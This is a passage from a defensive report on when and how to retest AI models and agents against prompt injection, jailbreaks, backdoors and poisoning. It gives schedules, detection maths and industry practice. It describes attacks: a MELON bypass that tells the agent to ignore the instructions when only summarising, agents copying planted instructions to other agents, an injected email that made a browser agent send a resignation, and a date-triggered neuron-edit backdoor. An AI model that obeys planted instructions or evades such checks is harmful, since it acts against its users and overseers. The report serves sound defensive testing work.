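Attackers also adapt to defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules). The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero, usually after tests with fixed lists of known attacks or generic search tools. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

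One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the agent's tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON flags an attack. An automated search for working attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. When the search was given details of how MELON works, it soon produced malicious instructions that told the agent to ignore them if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

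Nasr and colleagues used large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. An ordinary attacker might do worse. They also tested only attacks made through prompts, though they cite earlier work in which defences against backdoors and poisoning failed in the same way.

New kinds of attack appeared throughout 2026. In February, Bullwinkel and colleagues published their scanner for fixed triggers. In October, Hu and colleagues showed that ordinary prose in pretraining data could teach an agent to respond to a plausible file path. Lazarus, the backdoor made by editing a few neurons, followed in November. Given how the scanner works, it would probably miss both later backdoors, though this is an inference, not a measured result. A company that ran the scanner in March could have had an accurate report that covered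 neither attack.

Retrieval systems face new attacks too. In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents in simulations had read a planted instruction and copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). A test that deletes the ticket where the instruction was planted and checks only the original agent would miss the copies.

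### Which events call for which tests

The company can do much of this retesting in response to events instead of on a fixed schedule. For each event, the table lists quick checks and the slower tests the company may also need.

| Event | Quick checks | Slower tests |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | Compare its weights with the previous version and the base model; repeat earlier attacks | Trigger scan; hidden positive controls before a major release |
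| New batch of fine-tuning data | Run the usual review and filters; search for markers from past exercises | Fine-tune copies on planted examples if the supplier is new or the batch is unusually large |
| New training stage, data mixture or learning rate | Repeat earlier attacks after each stage | New dose-response experiment, with controls |
| New documents in an existing source | Plant a few harmless documents in an up-to-date copy and measure the retrieval rate | None, unless the rate changes |
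| New document source, search setting or embedding model | Measure the retrieval rate of documents already planted in the copy | Full retrieval test with harmless twins |
| New tool or wider permissions | Plant instructions that call for the new tool | Retrieval test in which testers adapt after each failure |
| Possible update to a rented model | Repeat earlier attacks, weekly if the provider gives no version number | Unusual prompts, compared with a reference model |
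| Newly published kind of attack | Check whether the assistant has the entry point it needs | Build a harmless version and see whether current tests detect it |
| Odd behaviour in use | Search the logs for the same action and for what came before it | Isolate the trigger or the retrieved passage responsible |

Software can run most of the quick checks whenever something changes. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists several free programs for this. Promptfoo can test an application automatically each time its developers change the code. NVIDIA's garak probes a model for common weaknesses, and Microsoft's PyRIT lets a red team script attacks that span several messages. The company would have to add its own triggers and planted tickets.

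Retraining experiments are too expensive to run after every change. The dose-response design suggested earlier takes 45 training runs. The company could run it two or three times a year, and sooner if it changes its training method or if a quick check gives a worrying result.

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If the company takes ten measurements a week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it can expect about 26 false alarms a year (10 × 52 × 0.05). Staff who investigate one every fortnight and find nothing will soon stop looking carefully. A stricter threshold, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per measurement, would reduce the total to about one every two years, but a real change would have to be larger to raise an alarm. Repeating the test on new prompts before investigating would also remove many false alarms.

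### How long poison can stay undetected

Suppose that one round of testing has a probability p of finding a particular piece of poison. If the rounds are independent, the chance of finding it within n rounds is:

P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.3, eight rounds give a 94% chance and nine give 96%, so the company needs nine rounds to reach 95%. How long that takes depends on the interval between rounds. The table assumes that the poison arrives just after a round finishes.

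| Interval between rounds | Average time to find it | Time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.3 weeks | 9 weeks |
| One month | 3.3 months | 9 months |
| Three months | 10 months | 27 months |
| One year | 3.3 years | 9 years |

A better test can partly make up for a longer interval. If each quarterly round had an 80% chance of finding the poison, two rounds would be enough, but they would take six months, which is still slower than running the weaker test weekly. Testing when something changes, instead of waiting for the next scheduled round, shortens the delay further. If the company examines a contractor's batch on arrival, it may find the poison before training on it.

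### When every round has the same blind spot

The nine-week figure is right only if each round has an independent chance of finding the backdoor. If the company sends the same prompts to the same model every week and the trigger isn't among them, it will miss the backdoor every time.

Suppose a share b of possible poisons is completely out of the test's reach, and each round finds any of the others with probability q. Then:

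P(found) = (1 − b) × [1 − (1 − q)^n]

If b = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the first round still has a 30% chance of success, but later rounds add much less than they would if all poison were within reach. In the last column below, b = 0.7 and q = 1, so the first round finds everything the test can ever find.

| Rounds | Every round independent | Half of poisons out of reach | Every round identical |
|---|---|---|---|
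| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 30% |
| 9 | 96% | 50% | 30% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 50% | 30% |

The first round looks the same in all three cases, so a team can't tell from one success rate how much it would gain by repeating the test.

A blind spot can persist even when software writes new attacks for every round. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which learn by trial and error to write prompt injections. Each attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, and the researchers then used the successful attacks to train the model to resist. They tested the retrained models with three kinds of attack that were not used in the training.

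| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate during the search | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after retraining, in the worst of the three tests | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The attacker that found more successful attacks produced the weaker defence. He et al. attribute this partly to repetition. Once an attacker found a trick that worked, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished, it kept using that trick. Both tools had rules to encourage variety, but the rules measured only differences in wording. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that RL-Hammer satisfied its rule by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

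A difference of eight tasks out of 40 is small, and the researchers had picked those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. Zorz notes that the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried. These attacks were prompt injections, but a program that generates trigger candidates could get stuck in the same way, for example by producing thousands of strange strings and no ordinary file paths.

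### What to include in each round

Each round should combine a fixed set of old attacks, some new attacks and a new positive control.

The fixed set, known as a regression set, contains every attack that has worked, along with the harmless versions that should fail. Running it after each change shows whether an old weakness has returned. Because the prompts stay the same, the company can compare results from different months.

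A model that resists the attacks in the regression set may still be vulnerable to new ones. Shi and colleagues tested 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. When the researchers developed new attacks directly against Gemini 2.5, the best one got the model to leak a passport number through a calendar tool in 94.6% of cases. The best attack through an email tool worked 53.6% of the time. The old and new prompts covered different tools and data, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the old attacks alone would have made Gemini 2.5 look much safer than it was.

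Old attacks are still worth keeping. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of attack on eight defences, once with attacks developed against the undefended model and once with attacks developed against the defended one. The attacks developed against the undefended model did better in eight of the 24 combinations. The researchers suspect that some defences give an automated attacker poor feedback, so it fails to find the remaining weaknesses.

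The regression set also becomes less useful once developers train on it, because a model may learn to resist only those exact prompts. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains that Google keeps some examples out of training for this reason. The company should hold out whole techniques as well as individual prompts. Otherwise the held-out examples will be rewordings of the ones it trained on.

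New attacks can come from the company's own testers, published research and outsiders. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes a public contest offering $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models. A small company can't offer prizes that large, but it can build a harmless version of each relevant attack that others publish. It should count distinct techniques as well as successful attacks, since 7,000 successful attacks may use only a few techniques.

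The positive control should be new each round because testers remember the previous one. A hidden set of planted backdoors also provides an estimate of p, the chance that a round finds a given backdoor. If the testers find three of ten, p is about 0.3, though with so few backdoors the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Leaving the same ten backdoors in place for a few rounds, without telling the testers which they found, can reveal whether the test keeps missing the same ones. If every round had an independent 30% chance of finding each backdoor, the testers should have found about five different ones after two rounds and six or seven after three. If they find the same three every time, more rounds of that test won't help. The colleague who planted the backdoors should then show the testers what they missed, so they can change the test, and should plant different ones for the next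 round.

### How large developers do it

According to Google DeepMind (2025), looking for weaknesses by hand is slow and inefficient when models change so quickly, so its automated system continuously attacks past, current and future versions of Gemini. Shi and colleagues report that building a highly effective attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

In April 2026, Gavish described the routine for Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs. New attacks come from Google's human testers, its automated attackers, outside researchers who earn rewards, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is a duplicate, classify it by technique and assign it to someone. Software then generates variants for training and testing. To measure a defence, the team simulates attacks on the whole application with the defence on and then off. Some fixes, such as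 blocking a type of web address, need only a change of settings, so Google can deploy them before it has retrained a model.

OpenAI applies a similar cycle to the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that tries each attack on a simulated copy of the agent, reads a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack. This gives it an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's reasoning. In one attack, a planted email contained instructions to send the user's resignation to the chief executive, and the agent followed them when the user asked it to write an out-of-office reply. After the automated attacker discovered a new class of such attacks, OpenAI retrained the agent and strengthened the safeguards around it.

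OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had trained every production model since GPT-5.3 against increasingly strong automated attackers. An early version of the attacker found a new kind of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on the later GPT-5.6 Sol. Several of OpenAI's older tests for indirect prompt injection had become nearly useless for comparing new models, because the latest model passed them more than 97% of the time.

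After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections (those in the user's own message) succeeded against the model. This shows that the training worked against that attacker, but He and colleagues' results suggest that unfamiliar techniques need a separate test.

It is less clear how much of the testing people should still do. In a comparison by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 contest entrants together broke every defence in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios and human testers in 13%. The two studies used different tasks and models, and OpenAI had given GPT-Red as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, so most companies will have weaker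 automated attackers and will need human testers more.

Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends several rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can introduce a new weakness. It describes the aim as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain, since no system can be completely secure.

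The Google and OpenAI programmes described here deal with prompt injection, where testers can plant a text and see the result within minutes. For backdoors in the weights, a useful starting point is Microsoft's advice, reported by Pogorelec, to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

### The case for testing once

Some systems hardly change, so repeating last month's test on them would add very little. For example, a company might run a downloaded model on its own computers, check the file's hash each time it loads, and give the model no document search, memory or internet access. No new poison can reach this model through training or retrieval. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a model isolated from the network can't send data out by itself, whatever its weights contain.

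For such a system, one thorough test is reasonable, with two qualifications. First, a backdoor may depend on something that changes outside the file. In one of Microsoft's examples of Lazarus, described by Pogorelec, a change of date activates the backdoor during a routine task, so the test should include future dates. Second, the company should test again when researchers discover a relevant new kind of backdoor. A thorough test in September 2026 would probably not have included a search for a few edited neurons, and an unchanged hash would only show that any edit made before the download was still there.

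### Spending the money elsewhere

A stronger objection is that money for repeated tests would do more good if spent on tracking where models and data come from and limiting what agents can do. These measures can work against attacks nobody has thought of yet. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolation, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. OpenAI, which has invested heavily in testing, expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved and also advises users to keep its browser agent logged out of sites the agent doesn't need.

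There is also little evidence that the most elaborate attacks are in real use. As of November 2026, Microsoft had not seen anyone use Lazarus. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no public record, up to early August, of hidden rules in many agents leading to coordinated destruction, although each step had worked separately in experiments.

A company that has not limited its agent's permissions should do that before paying for retraining experiments. But the quick checks cost little and can show whether the limits still hold after someone adds a tool or changes a setting. The limits don't stop an agent from repeating false facts or recommending insecure code. Testing also shows which protections are worth having. Shi and colleagues found that placing a warning after the retrieved text reduced the success rate of the strongest attack on Gemini 2.5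 in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. They add that the warning could be hard to use in a real product, because users sometimes want the model to share private information.

### When testing becomes a routine

Staff who test constantly can end up running the same suite, filing the same report and changing nothing. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed the industry's use of red teaming and warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Results from He and colleagues give this warning some support, since they show that thousands of successful attacks can add very little.

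They also suggest a remedy, their own system PIPETTE, which sorts successful attacks by technique and gives its attacker an extra reward for finding a new one. According to Zorz, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained this way. Attackers who could revise their attempts about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 difficult tasks. PIPETTE also trains the model differently, so the greater variety of attacks may not explain all of the improvement.

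A company can tell when its testing has become routine by recording, for each round, how many new techniques the testers tried, how many planted backdoors they found and what the company changed as a result. If three rounds in a row add no techniques and miss the same planted backdoors, the company should spend the money on a different test.

### Annual audits

The law is starting to require regular checks, but at much longer intervals. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

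A yearly audit is too infrequent to be the main way to find poison. If each audit had a 30% chance of finding it, reaching a 95% chance would take nine years, during which a developer might release dozens of checkpoints. An outside auditor is better used to check whether the company's own testing works. The auditor could plant new positive controls, repeat a sample of past tests, and pick several checkpoints or new document sources from the year to check whether each one prompted the tests it should have. To make this possible, the company has to keep a dated log of every change, the tests that followed it, and any tests it decided to skip.
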